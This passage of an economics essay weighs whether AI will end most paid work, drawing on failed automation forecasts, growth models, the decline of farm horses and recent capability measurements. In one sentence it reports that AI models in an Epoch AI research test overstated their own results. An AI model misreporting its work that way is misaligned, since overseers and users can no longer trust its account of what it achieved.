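Kahneman's favorite example was a textbook that he and some colleagues were writing. They guessed it would take about two years. He then asked one of them, a curriculum expert named Seymour Fox, about comparable teams. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed at least seven years. The book took eight years. In an extract in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's warning a fluke, but argues that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly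 chosen".

That condition is easier to meet for rail forecasts than for forecasts of the end of work. Collins reports in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51 percent. The figure comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who has built a database of major projects. Planners can use it to correct a new estimate, but nobody has a similar database of economies in which machines learned to do most jobs.

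Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a comparison the *reference class problem*. The same event belongs to many classes, and its probability changes with the class. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this troubles every leading interpretation of probability, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency. A forecast that AI will end most paid work belongs with earlier forecasts that machines would soon do so, none of which came true. It also resembles forecasts that machines would wipe out a particular trade, which often came true, as they did for typists and telephone operators. Or the right comparison may be with farm horses, which lost their work once engines could do nearly all of it for less.

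Kahneman advises starting with what is typical of the class and then adjusting for what is special about the case. To guess a woman's height, he would start with the average for women in her city, then guess higher if he learned that her son was the center of his school basketball team. AI's ability to do many different kinds of work is the same sort of information, and people disagree about how large an adjustment it justifies.

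### Counting the failures

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, devised a rule for predicting the next result from a run of earlier ones. It treats every possible success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no successes in five trials, the next has a probability of 1 in 7. With none in one trial, it is 1 in 3. The answer therefore depends heavily on what counts as a trial:

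| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Each famous forecast: two from Marx, then those of 1964, 1982–83 and 1995 | 5 | 14% |
| Only the forecasts that jobs would disappear | 3 | 20% |
| One long alarm about the digital computer | 1 | 33% |
| Each year since Mortimer's warning about sawmills in 1772 | 254 | 0.4% for one year, 7% for twenty |

Marx mainly predicted poverty and class conflict, not the end of work, so the row with three forecasts fits the argument better than the row with five. The high figures are also largely due to Laplace's starting assumption, which sets the success rate at 1 in 2 before any trial. Few people in 1964 would have given the end of work a 50% chance, and a lower starting estimate would reduce the figure in every row.

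The rule also assumes that each trial is independent, like another toss of the same coin, but the alarms were connected. Robert Heilbroner signed the Triple Revolution memorandum in 1964 and praised Rifkin's book three decades later, as Leontief did. All the forecasters were writing about digital computers that could not cook a meal or calm a frightened patient. If five people try a locked door on the same afternoon, the fifth failure adds little to the first, and none of them shows whether someone will unlock the door tomorrow. Computers improved enormously between 1964 and 1995, so the alarms were not just one trial repeated, but they amount to fewer than three independent trials.

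### Which theories the failures count against

A better test is to ask how strongly each theory of automation predicted the failures. Consider three theories:

- *Never*: machines never end the need for human labor.
- *Threshold*: machines end it, but only once they can do nearly everything cheaply.
- *Spread*: machines end it as computers spread through factories and offices.

Suppose each theory starts with a probability of one third. If the need for labor never ends, the alarms of 1964 and 1995 were certain to prove false. If it ends only at a threshold, they were almost certain to, because the machines of the time were nowhere near doing everything. Say the chance of a false alarm was 98 percent in 1964 and 95 percent in 1995, which makes 93 percent for both. If the spread of computers were enough, each alarm might have had only a 20 percent chance of proving false, or 4 percent for both.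 Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by these figures and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

| Theory | Before | Chance that both alarms prove false | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 100% | 51% |
| Threshold | 33% | 93% | 47% |
| Spread | 33% | 4% | 2% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern holds under any reasonable change to them. The failed forecasts almost rule out the theory most alarmists held. They barely help distinguish *never* from *threshold*, because the failures were to be expected under both theories. Even ten failed forecasts, each with a 95 percent chance of failing under *threshold*, would favor *never* by less than two to one.

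The outlook for AI then depends mostly on how close the threshold is. Based on the probabilities in the table, the chance that the need for labor ends is roughly one in four if there is an even chance of reaching the threshold within twenty years, and a few percent if the chance of reaching it is 5 percent. The failed forecasts provide no direct evidence about which of these inputs is right.

Nilsson set out most of *threshold* in 1984, when he warned about machines able to fill the new jobs as well as the old ones. It therefore doesn't deserve the low starting probability it would have if believers had invented it after 1995 to rescue a failed prediction. The history of farm horses also fits it. *Never* is itself a bold claim, because it covers machines far more capable than any that economists have been able to study.

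The false alarms are stronger evidence against people's ability to recognize that the threshold is near. Suppose the chance that it is near is 10 percent, judging only by what machines can do, and that prominent people would sound the alarm nine times in ten if it were. If they sound it only one time in ten when the threshold is not near, a new alarm should raise the chance to 50 percent. If they sound it half the time when it is not near, which is closer to the record since 1960, a new alarm should raise the chance to only 17 percent.

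However, 17 is still more than 10. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but it does not make fires any rarer. Similarly, people who have heard too many failed forecasts have good reason to ignore the latest one and examine the technology itself, but no reason to think the danger is smaller than they would have thought without any forecasts.

### Earlier claims that this time was different

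Earlier forecasters made the same argument that defenders of the AI forecast usually make now, that the new machines are unlike the old ones. The Triple Revolution memorandum declared that a new era of production had begun, as different from the industrial era as industry had been from farming. Leontief, Nilsson and Rifkin each had a plausible reason why the machines of their own time would cause mass joblessness when earlier ones had not. It did not follow in any of the four cases. After four failures, Laplace's rule would give a fifth such claim a 1 in 6 chance of being right.

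Leontief's case shows how a claim of novelty can go wrong. He described a prosperous Iowa farm family that had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with horses. By 1982 they had machines, shorter hours and a much higher standard of living, because income from their equipment more than made up for any lost wages. He called the change smooth and practically painless. But Conversable Economist points out that farming's share of American workers fell from between 25 and 30 percent to 2 or 3 percent in the fifty years to 1982, so roughly nine in ten of the family's neighbors had left farming. Leontief underestimated how disruptive the old technology had been, which made the new one look more exceptional. He also wrote very little about the new industries that technology could create.

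This is a serious objection, because the computer's novelty once seemed as obvious as AI's now does to some people. But it has limits, because each claim combined a statement about what machines could do with an inference about jobs. The memorandum and Rifkin were mostly wrong about the machines, and Leontief was at least premature. No one could test Nilsson's inference, because the machines it concerned did not exist for decades afterward. These four mistakes about the power of computers are a good reason to check the power of AI with great care, but they don't refute the idea that sufficiently powerful machines would replace people.

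Forecasts that assume nothing has changed can also fail. For much of the nineteenth century, railways increased the demand for horses, which carried passengers and goods to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 who trusted that record would have been wrong to expect the internal combustion engine to do the same.

Recent forecasts about AI have also mostly erred in the opposite direction. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, underestimated them most. The full study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion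 Tournament*, found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about every invention.

These questions were about test scores, not jobs. A forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate how quickly employers will stop needing people. The record of failed novelty claims therefore counts less against forecasts of AI's abilities than against confident forecasts of their effect on employment.

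### How well long-range forecasts have done

Several researchers have checked large collections of old predictions on many subjects. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, mostly by governments and international bodies. A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted date. For a ten-year forecast, that meant within three years either way. About 35 percent succeeded:

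| Subject or method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 41% |
| Technology | 37% |
| The economy | 18% |
| Extending trends in data | 48% |
| Asking experts | 16% |

Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. One source was a model of the world economy that Leontief and his colleagues had built for the United Nations, and 4 of its 16 forecasts succeeded.

The 18 percent is not the probability that a forecast of mass joblessness will come true. A forecast of economic growth can fail by narrowly missing a number, while whether most adults will have jobs is a much less precise question. The researchers also excluded more than 300 other forecasts because they lacked the time or information to check them. The economic forecasts relied heavily on scenarios, a method with a poor record on other subjects too.

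Computing is the main exception to the poor results. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) asked a panel of experts to grade the list, and they judged about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications correct, but less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions, but the panel accepted only about 45 percent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

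The scores depend heavily on who assigns them. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy, but the programmer Dan Luu checked the same list of predictions and got 7 percent. Luu also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. He found that people who applied one big idea to every subject did badly, while people with deep knowledge of a single field did better. However, he chose his examples of the latter group from memory, which may have favored them.

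Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, took a kinder view in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He hired researchers to score predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, chosen because they were famous for their stories, not their accuracy. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky argues that even this record is good enough to justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously, especially since people have put more work into them. This is a reasonable argument against dismissing those forecasts, but it gives little reason to believe any particular one.

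The most useful pattern for judging AI is that futurists were far better at predicting what would become possible than when it would happen or how it would change society. This pattern comes from a LessWrong post, *Futurism's Track Record*, which reports impressions from many old predictions rather than a systematic count. Rifkin, for example, was right that computers would spread through banks and shops but wrong about employment there.

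### Forecasts that prompt a response

A warning can also turn out wrong because people act on it. In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton gave Marx's prediction of growing misery as an example. He argued that socialists who spread the prediction helped persuade workers to organize, and that collective bargaining then slowed the trends Marx had predicted.

This defense works only if the response was large enough, came early enough and affected the right causes. In Marx's case, it explains at most part of the outcome. British real wages were already rising before he had many readers. Unions may have helped workers later, as successful strikes seem to have done in Prussia.

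The United States never adopted the forecasters' main remedies, a guaranteed income and a shorter working week, and employment grew anyway. This makes it harder to argue that the American forecasts failed because people heeded the warnings.

When a response to a forecast prevented the predicted harm, the failed forecast was not simply a false alarm. If a town builds a levee after a flood warning and stays dry, that is not evidence that it should ignore the next warning.

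### Keeping the AI forecast testable

The claim that people will lose their jobs once machines can do nearly everything can't be refuted if job losses are the only sign that machines have reached that threshold. Believers could then explain any year of high employment by saying that the machines were not good enough yet. The definition of the threshold therefore has to leave employment out.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, lists faults that make old forecasts hard to learn from, including vague wording, missing probabilities and the lack of a simple method to compare them with. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it didn't define a high-IQ machine. Tao Lin's statement is better because it gives a rough date for matching human experts. But it gives no date for job losses, which Lin expects to depend partly on how fast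 companies build robots.

A forecaster who wanted to avoid these faults could publish something like this in advance:

| Commitment | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Ability | By 2035, AI and robots can do 95% of a sample of paid tasks for less than a worker on $15 an hour |
| New work | The sample includes tasks that first appear after 2030, chosen by an independent panel |
| Effect on jobs | Within ten years of that point, fewer than half of people aged 25 to 54 have jobs |
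| Probability | 60% for the ability; 70% for the effect if the ability arrives |
| Exceptions | A named list of policies, such as a legal ban on replacing workers |

If the machines pass the test and employment holds up for ten years, the theory, or at least the forecaster's version of it, is wrong. If the machines fail the test, the forecaster got the date wrong, but the theory remains untested. Listing the exceptions beforehand would stop the forecaster from later attributing the continued employment to some minor law.

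Some economists have already made such commitments. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues collected dated forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 percent. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes that scenario as AI surpassing people in most cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050. They also expected annual growth of 3.5 percent and the richest tenth to hold 80 percent of wealth, up from 71 percent.

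Their forecasts also show why the choice of measure matters. In 2025, 62.6 percent of Americans over 15 were working or looking for work. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports forecasts of 59.2 percent for 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 55 percent if it progresses rapidly, with a range of 45.5 to 61 percent in the rapid case. A rate of 59 percent in 2050 would fit either scenario, and an aging population lowers the rate regardless of AI. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs would be a better test because aging affects it less.

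People who expect the AI forecast to fail should also say now what would change their minds. Someone who thinks machines will never end the need for labor, for example, should say how far employment would have to fall, and for how long.

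## Is AI general enough to break the historical pattern?

When machines took over tasks, people stayed employed largely by moving to new tasks that machines could not yet do. AI could break this pattern by learning the new tasks too. Suppose a law firm uses AI to review documents, and the savings let it offer a new service, such as a yearly check of all its clients' contracts. With earlier software, the firm would have needed people for that service, at least until programmers automated it. If AI can learn the work as quickly as a new employee and costs less, the firm has no reason to hire anyone for it.

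The argument depends on *generality*, the ability of one technology to do nearly all tasks, including newly created ones. AI would only have to do acceptable work for less than a worker can live on, not outperform people at everything.

Researchers use the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for AI that can perform every task people can. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains why new jobs might not protect people from it. The paper divides work into tiny "atomistic" tasks, such as reading a result or deciding whether to try again. New jobs combine these tasks differently but rarely add new ones. For example, prompt engineering, which looked like a new occupation in 2023, consists of deciding what you want from an AI model, writing instructions for it, and judging the answer. By 2025, The Wall Street Journal was calling the job obsolete, partly because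 models had become better at working out what users meant.

But mastering each part of a job does not guarantee combining them well. For example, someone can understand every clause in a contract and still negotiate poor terms.

### Models in which people run out of new tasks

Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, separates two kinds of machine. "Traditional" capital, such as a delivery van, makes a driver more productive but cannot replace the driver. "Advanced" capital, such as software that drives the van, does the driver's own tasks. Every good in the model requires some work from traditional capital and some from either people or advanced capital. Labor's share of income is then

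labor share = *ψ* × (1 − *i*)

where *ψ* is the fraction of spending that goes to the work people or advanced capital can do, and *i* is the fraction of goods for which advanced capital does it. If *ψ* is 60 percent, the labor share is 60 percent when *i* is zero and 30 percent when *i* is one half. Better vans leave the share unchanged, while better driving software lowers it.

In Susskind's full model, owners keep investing in advanced capital, *i* approaches one, and wages fall to zero. This is partly because he assumes that the stock of traditional capital (the vans) stays fixed while machine drivers multiply and improve without limit, so each extra driver, human or machine, adds less and less. If the supply of vans grew as fast as the supply of machine drivers, the labor share would still fall to zero, but wages would not have to.

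Susskind also gives evidence that economists have underestimated machines. They long assumed that computers could do only "routine" work, whose rules people can spell out. In 2003 they gave driving as an example of work that could not readily be automated, and a basic driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 their example was waiting on tables, and that same year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 ordering tablets. In 2015 their example was identifying a bird from a glimpse, and an app for that came out within months. These examples show that the limits of automation move quickly, but not that jobs disappear as a result; American restaurants still employ more than two million waiters.

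Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do steadily harder ones. In their model, wages can rise forever if task difficulty has no upper limit and enough very hard tasks remain. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest.

Wages can also fall before machines reach the limit. The table below applies Korinek and Suh's equations to one of their examples, an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labor. The amount of capital is fixed, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

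| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model, automation raises wages greatly for most of the process. The tasks that only people can do limit total output, so employers pay more and more for them. But beyond about 82 percent automation, too few of these tasks remain to keep labor scarce, and the wage falls by 85 percent, back to what it was before there were any machines. The model therefore predicts a long record of rising wages both for an economy that will never reach full automation and for one that is about to.

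Investment can limit the fall in wages, because new capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In one scenario, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long series of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates, much as Allen thinks they recovered after Engels' pause. The outlook for wages is worse if something nobody can produce, such as minerals, is in short supply.

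A hardest task plausibly exists, because a human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation, but we can't infer from this when machines will be able to do it. Korinek and Suh's scenarios in which they do so within five or twenty years use dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Nottingham notes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper about people losing influence to AI, is based on the version with a limit. Anyone who rejects the limit can therefore reject the chart.

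### When wages fall and when only the labor share does

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens after AGI arrives. He assumes that computers can do all work at some finite cost and that the supply of computing keeps growing. People can still earn money in this economy, because each hour they work frees up computing for something else. Their pay is limited to the value of what they free up:

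highest possible wage = computing needed to replicate an hour of work × value of a unit of computing

Suppose replicating an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes ten units of computing, and bookkeepers earn $30 an hour. At $8 a unit, an AI bookkeeper costs $80 an hour and no one will use it. If the price falls to $3, the AI costs the same as the person. The outcome after that depends on whether the price keeps falling.

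Take an economy with 100 such workers and no other source of income but computing. The prices of other goods stay constant.

| Units of computing per hour | Labor share | Wage if a unit stays at $3 | Wage if a unit gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | $30 | $30 (at $3) |
| 10,000 | 9% | $30 | $10 (at $1) |
| 100,000 | 1% | $30 | $3 (at 30 cents) |

The labor share collapses whether or not wages fall, because the workers contribute the equivalent of 1,000 units of computing while the computers contribute more and more. Wages don't fall if extra computing remains equally valuable and replicating a worker takes as much computing as before. They do fall if extra computing becomes less useful, for example because land or energy runs short, or if better programs reduce the computing needed to replace a worker. If bookkeeping took five units instead of ten, the limit on a bookkeeper's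 wage would drop from $30 to $15 even if the price of computing stayed the same.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. If some of them could earn more by moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they used to, a competitive economy would already have arranged for them to do so. However, this argument requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. A zone that had to bid against data centers for land and electricity might produce much less than before.

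Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that the guarantee would help today's workers. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all, but people now earn wages in a partly automated economy. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers end up no worse off than before there were machines, but with 85 percent less than at the peak.

Individual workers can also lose while the group gains. If an essential task can only be done by human translators, they can charge extra because their skill is scarce. Once AI can do the last such task, that extra pay disappears at once. Restrepo expects sudden losses of this kind if progress depends mainly on new AI methods, and more gradual changes if it depends on the supply of computing.

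### The horse comparison

If AI does prove general, the best historical comparison may be with workhorses. For most of the Industrial Revolution, new technology increased demand for them. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road. Some people expected canals to make many horses unnecessary, but cheaper transport led customers to ship far more goods. Railways did reduce demand for coach horses, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But short trips to and from the stations more than made up for this, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

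Tractors, cars and trucks then took over nearly all of the work. Approximate official counts for American farms show the change:

| | 1915 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules | 26m | 19m | 14m | 8m | 3m |
| Tractors | under 0.1m | 0.9m | 1.6m | 3.4m | 4.7m |

The change was hard to see on a typical farm. In 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker had assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses, but manufacturers kept improving them.

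Comparative advantage did not save horses. In an example from the same essay, a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at plowing, and each acre it plows frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But the farmer will keep the horse only if that extra hauling earns more than the horse costs to keep. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which helped horses for a while, but they still needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

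The economy also reorganized around the new machines. Towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed hitching posts, so horses became less useful even though they were as strong as before. Similarly, in an office staffed mostly by AI systems that exchange thousands of messages a minute, a person who is good at coordinating colleagues might slow the work down.

Unlike horses, people can own shares in AI companies and live on the income, though this will help most of them only if share ownership becomes much more widespread. People can also vote, as Leontief pointed out, and a society can decide to keep certain work for people, just as the Amish choose to keep plowing with horses.

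The most important difference between people and horses so far has been that people can retrain. Horses could do little besides pull and carry, while farm laborers' children became typists and nurses. But retraining helps only if AI doesn't learn the new job before people do. Using it to answer the generality argument therefore assumes that the argument is wrong.

The history of horses shows that a technology can suddenly replace workers after a century in which earlier technologies made them more valuable, but it doesn't show that AI is such a technology. Canals and railways also looked revolutionary, and demand for horses grew as both spread.

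### What could protect workers

Computing may stay scarce for a long time, which would keep the limit on wages high. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that all the world's computers could do about 10^21 in 2023. By those figures, the brains of eight billion people had at least 80,000 times the capacity of the machines. If machine capacity grew tenfold every three years, it would take about fifteen years to catch up. But many jobs use only a small part of what a brain can do, and the pocket calculator replaced much human effort with almost no computing. Scarce computing therefore protects work that needs a lot of it better than it protects work in general.

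Tasks that AI cannot do may also limit the gains from the tasks it can do. Suppose building a house takes 20 hours of design and 80 hours of construction, and AI makes the design free. If the designers become builders, the same workforce can build only 25 percent more houses, and everyone still has a job. Zhao (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the economist Jason Furman said at a Harvard event in September 2026 that such weak links may limit how much AI can raise growth. This is a strong argument against expecting explosive growth from AI that handles only office work. The remaining tasks protect wages for as long as they need many people, so the argument is less reassuring if AI keeps learning to do them.

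Some customers want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since people watch sports for the human struggle. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. If people always spent 30 percent of their income on such services, the workers would together receive that share, and their pay could grow with the economy indefinitely.

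Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He asks whether parents would refuse an AI that was much better at diagnosing their sick child because it lacked the human touch. Most parents probably would not, but medicine is the example that best supports his view, because patients mainly want to get well. Marathon fans want to watch people run, and not many would come to see a faster machine. No one knows whether there would be enough work that people want done by a human to employ billions. Live performance, sports and religion employ only a small part of the workforce today.

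Robots are much less versatile than AI that works with text and code. Walking across uneven ground feels easy to people because evolution gave them a great deal of brain for it, but it takes a machine a lot of computation. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control whatever machinery they need. He may eventually be right, but automating the work of plumbers and nurses will take longer than he allows for. AI could still cause serious harm before robots improve. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy then grows 15 percent a year, but unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent, and workers as a whole receive 45 percent of income instead of 60. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds only a tenth of a percentage point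 to the unemployment rate.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think change will be slow for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and changing how organizations work, and they expect the last step to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the flow of work, which took around forty years. The two also expect people to do more work directing and supervising AI.

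Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. But asking a chatbot for help with an email is much easier than redesigning a hospital around AI, so early use is a poor guide to how long deeper changes will take. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker on supervision, because if one person can oversee the work of twenty AI systems, supervision can keep people in control without employing many of them. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it does not determine whether enough work will remain for them.

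### Economists disagree about different questions

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, places Anton Korinek among the "alarmed" and Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu among the "patient". It traces the disagreement to different expectations about when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs.

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal brought together Korinek, David Autor and Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, to debate whether AI would cause mass job losses. Korinek has argued that if researchers succeed in building AGI, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" that eventually rewards workers. Autor said in the discussion, quoted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, that technology automates some work but also creates new work and kinds of expertise. He did not expect human judgment, empathy and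 know-how to lose their economic value. Gimbel is more concerned with the transition. She said in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that the pressing question about the shock was "how painful is it going to be?"

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Korinek describes what would happen if AI could do everything, while Autor doubts that it will make human abilities worthless. Gimbel asks about the years before anyone knows whether it will. Autor could accept Korinek's conclusion about AGI and still be right about the next decade.

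The newspaper also asked 16 economists for forecasts. Chandar reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all of them expected AI to raise productivity. Eight expected no change in the number of jobs, two expected a net gain, and five, including Restrepo and Acemoglu, expected a net loss. Acemoglu nevertheless doubts that today's AI is truly general. In an exchange reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he defines intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings, and suggests that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead. Employers may not care about this distinction if the AI does the job, but if its abilities are very uneven, people will keep the tasks it does badly.

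### What machines could do in 1964, 1995 and 2026

The generality argument would have been wrong in 1964 or 1995, because the computers of the time were so limited:

| | 1964 | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Algebra problems in simple English | Dictation, with a pause after each word | Conversation, reports, computer programs |
| Games and mathematics | Respectable checkers | World-class checkers and strong chess | Proofs of famous open problems |
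| Physical work | A few factory arms repeating fixed movements | Many factory robots; a van that steered itself on highways | Driverless taxis in some cities; few versatile robots |
| Taking on a new task | Programmers write a new program | Programmers write a new program or train a narrow one on examples | A user describes the task in words, often adding documents and tools |

The most important difference is that the same AI model can do many kinds of task. In 1964 and 1995, new tasks protected workers because someone had to write new software before a computer could do them. Today one model can draft a contract, find a fault in a program and plan an experiment, so a new task may protect workers for much less time than it used to.

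METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

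However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. If a model succeeds half the time and a program can check its answers, five independent attempts at a task give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. If a project requires five tasks of the same difficulty in a row, and nobody can tell whether each one worked, the chance of getting them all right is about 3 percent. A negotiation or management decision usually allows only one attempt, and it may take years to learn whether it went well.

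Mathematics also has checkable answers, but it was thought to require originality, which Frey and Osborne considered an obstacle to automation. During a wave of AI results, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, by one count (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, December 2026). That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching many cases, made up a smaller share of the AI results than of earlier human ones. AI can therefore do highly original work, at least where it can test its ideas.

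*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a clear weakness in AI's ability to invent new methods. Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently discovered and the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

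This counts against the claim that AI can already do any intellectual task, because the models failed even though they could measure their progress. But the comparison was demanding, since Epoch AI chose a method already known to work, and most human researchers given the same assignment would probably not have discovered it either. One test of invention is also weak evidence about payroll, tutoring or customer service, which employ far more people.

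Current AI is far more general than any technology behind the earlier alarms, but it has not reached the level Restrepo assumes. Its ability to learn new tasks has weakened one of the main protections workers had in 1964 and 1995. The evidence is strongest for computer work that people can check, and much weaker for physical work and for jobs that depend on trust or long experience of one workplace.

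### Capability, cost and adoption

A machine may be able to do a job without being the cheapest way to do it. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is 880,000 hours, as many as a person would work in about 440 years. That much computing may be worth the cost for a famous problem but not for an ordinary one. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as inspecting products. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that yearly gains in the speed of standard processors fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2018, though specialized AI chips and better algorithms have since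 kept costs falling.

Employers may also keep people even when a machine is both capable and cheap. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. He was mostly right about the technology, and American regulators have since approved more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but hospitals are short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with a patient's history, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for the report. *Messy Jobs* (2026), a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, says that AI can automate one task in a job without automating the job (quoted in Chicago Booth Review).

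Adoption often requires other investments. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at the Harvard event that companies have to reorganize their data and give AI enough background information before it can help much. That takes time and money, so productivity may not rise until long after the technology becomes available.

Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what that staff did. If he is right, the council would need to produce three and a half times as much work to keep all 35 people busy. He adds that reproducing the council's past work is different from deciding what it should do in future, and that junior staff learn by doing the work AI would take over. An employer who hires only the ten may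 save money now but have trouble finding experienced economists later.

Because of these delays, employment figures reflect what firms have done with AI more than what it can do. In an office with 100 tasks, for example, AI might be able to do 60, cost less than staff for 35 of those, and have taken over 10. Employment so far would reflect only those 10. Even if AI never improved, the office could hand over another 25 tasks as managers reorganized the work, and 25 more if computing became cheap enough.

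## Do early employment data show a break from the past?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, most Americans who want a job still have one. If firms need decades to reorganize around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the first years should bring a lot of experimenting, some new tasks and few job losses.

But steady employment so far is also consistent with the view that AI will eventually end the need for most human labor. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise for most of the transition to full automation. Steady employment is therefore evidence mainly against predictions of mass joblessness by now.

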